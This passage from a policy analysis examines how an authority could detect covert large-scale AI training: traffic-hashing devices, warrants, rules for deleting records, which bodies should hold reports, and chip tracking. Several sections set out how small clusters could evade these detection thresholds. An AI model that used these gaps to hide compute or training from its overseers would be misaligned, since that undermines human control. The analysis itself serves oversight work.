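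1. A device on the cables between a data center and the outside world calculates a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator stores the data.
3. If the inspector later questions some of the traffic, the operator sends those data to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspector.

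The hash would reveal any change an operator made to the stored data. The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending the results of a covert run out of the data center. It would not directly stop the run itself, and it cannot find an undeclared data center. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Warrants, deletion dates and audits

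Before inspectors enter a site or read any content, a judge should review the evidence. For international inspections, Scher suggests a judge appointed with the host country's consent. The main drawback is delay. If a network has a 95 percent chance of catching a 4.5-month run, a warrant that takes a week lowers the chance of catching it in time to about 94 percent, and one that takes a month lowers it to 90 percent.

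Requiring suspicion of a particular owner would weaken detection much more, because it would rule out the random inspections needed to find small clusters behind a large business's meter. Parshall points out that American inspectors can use administrative warrants for commercial sites. To get one, an inspector can show that a neutral plan selected the site, without having evidence against its owner. Publishing the random draw would help prove that the selection was neutral.

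Deletion dates should depend on how long each kind of record stays useful. If the authority deleted all cloud records after 90 days, it would never have records of more than an eighth of a 24-month run at once. It could still catch the run from the number of chips in use, because Seferis and Fist would flag anyone using more than about 1,300. So the authority could delete second-by-second readings after 30 days and keep only each job's size, dates and customer code for three years.

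The three-year limit would mainly weaken investigations that begin with a late tip. If covert runs came to light as slowly as the wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's whistleblower cases, the authority would often have deleted the earliest records by then. The hashing scheme would let operators keep the underlying data longer without giving the authority a larger database to search.

The authority should not delete its own search logs on the same schedule. EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) says the Sacramento utility kept few of its communications with police. The lawyers had to work through nearly 100,000 pages, subpoena other local governments and question seven witnesses under oath. They asked the court for about $2.09 million in fees.

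An outside auditor with complete logs could detect improper searches with much less effort. If 2 percent of searches were improper, checking 150 at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Audits barely reduce the network's ability to detect covert training, although the auditor becomes one more person who could leak a suspect's name.

### Who should hold the reports

| Holder | Main strength | Main danger | Use against a secret state project |
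|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Can demand reports, fine companies and seek warrants | The government may use the data for policing or trade policy | Almost none, because the suspect holds the evidence |
| International body | Can compare countries' records | A rival state may use the data to plan export controls or an attack | Some, if foreign chip makers report to it directly |
| Independent clearing house | Can link customers' jobs without giving governments their names | It depends on its funders and cannot enter a site | Little, because the host government can shut it down |

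No single body is suited to hold all the records, but they are easy to divide among several. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns chips less sensitive than declarations of how they use them, so chip makers could report sales to an international body. Aarne and Petrie describe such a body keeping a chip registry and making random visits to check that the registered owners still have their chips.

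Cloud providers could send coded job records to the clearing house and keep the customers' names. When a customer's jobs added up to a possible covert run, the clearing house would alert the national regulator, which would ask the provider for the name and seek a warrant if necessary. Nobody would then hold enough information to browse the whole industry. The division would add a few days to each case and make chance discoveries less likely, because no analyst could look through all the records together.

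### When a dangerous run could fit in a house

These safeguards work only while dangerous training needs a lot of computing. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the amount needed falls either threefold a year or, under a strict treaty that slows research, by a factor of 1.5. The table shows what a 24-month run would then require:

| FLOP needed | H100s | Power | Reached at threefold a year | Reached at 1.5-fold a year |
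|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2,000 | 3.2 MW | Now | Now |
| 10²⁵ | 200 | 320 kW | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10²⁴ | 20 | 32 kW | 4 years | 11 years |
| 10²³ | 2 | 3.2 kW | 6 years | 17 years |

The 10²³ FLOP run would use less power than Sacramento's threshold for suspecting a household. To find it through electricity records, an authority would have to repeat the Sacramento program nationwide. The table's figures depend on the trend continuing and on the model fitting on so few chips, and neither is certain.

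The research that lowers these requirements may already use too little computing to detect. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 innovations used to train two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used to develop each one from the paper that introduced it. A limit of 8 H100 chips would still have allowed about half of them. Scher, who cites this finding, calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

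Eight H100s would take about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so this research is not itself a covert run. But it could let a later run use fewer chips and so escape notice.

Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, so real research probably used more computing than estimated. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully. New methods have also been using more computing over time. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to notice. That growth may reflect what researchers could afford rather than what they needed.

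### What the authority could control instead

One reply is to track new chips from the factory, which doesn't require searching small buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this still works as the threshold falls, because inspectors track each chip whatever the size of the cluster it joins. One company makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips and three make the high-bandwidth memory, so tracking these supplies intrudes on very few people. But tracking new chips doesn't cover chips already in unknown hands, and if two H100s were enough, a developer might manage with exempt consumer cards.

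Another option is to restrict access to advanced models. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research, a covert project will need only chips and a capable model, not human experts. An agreement could require companies to guard the weights of such models, or prevent companies from developing them. Scher suggests, for example, limiting code to 5 percent of a model's training data. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state. Scher also considers having classifiers check everything users ask models on monitored chips, but that would fail the content test and affect ordinary users.

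The authority could also accept that small-scale research will go unseen and concentrate on detecting when someone uses the results. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need big clusters to test them. Scher proposes automated reviews of training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Banning the research would also discourage people from doing it. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level.

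Aarne and Petrie go further and argue that governing the moving frontier may be enough. Better algorithms also improve the largest models, so those with the most computing power should stay ahead and could use their models to build defenses. This is plausible for threats that better defenses can stop, but less reassuring if a fixed level of capability is catastrophic in itself or a treaty has stopped the frontier from moving.

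Of these options, chip tracking does the most to keep the network limited, because it gives the authority a reason not to keep lowering its search threshold. Suppose the authority never searches for clusters smaller than 16 H100s. On the table's assumptions, clusters below that threshold will be able to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP capability in a little over four years at the threefold rate, about 12 years at the 1.5-fold rate, and less than two years at the 16-fold rate MIRI considers possible.

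Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate thresholds as the technology changes. The law should require legislators' approval to lower the threshold below 16 chips, along with a public estimate of how many more people the network would watch.
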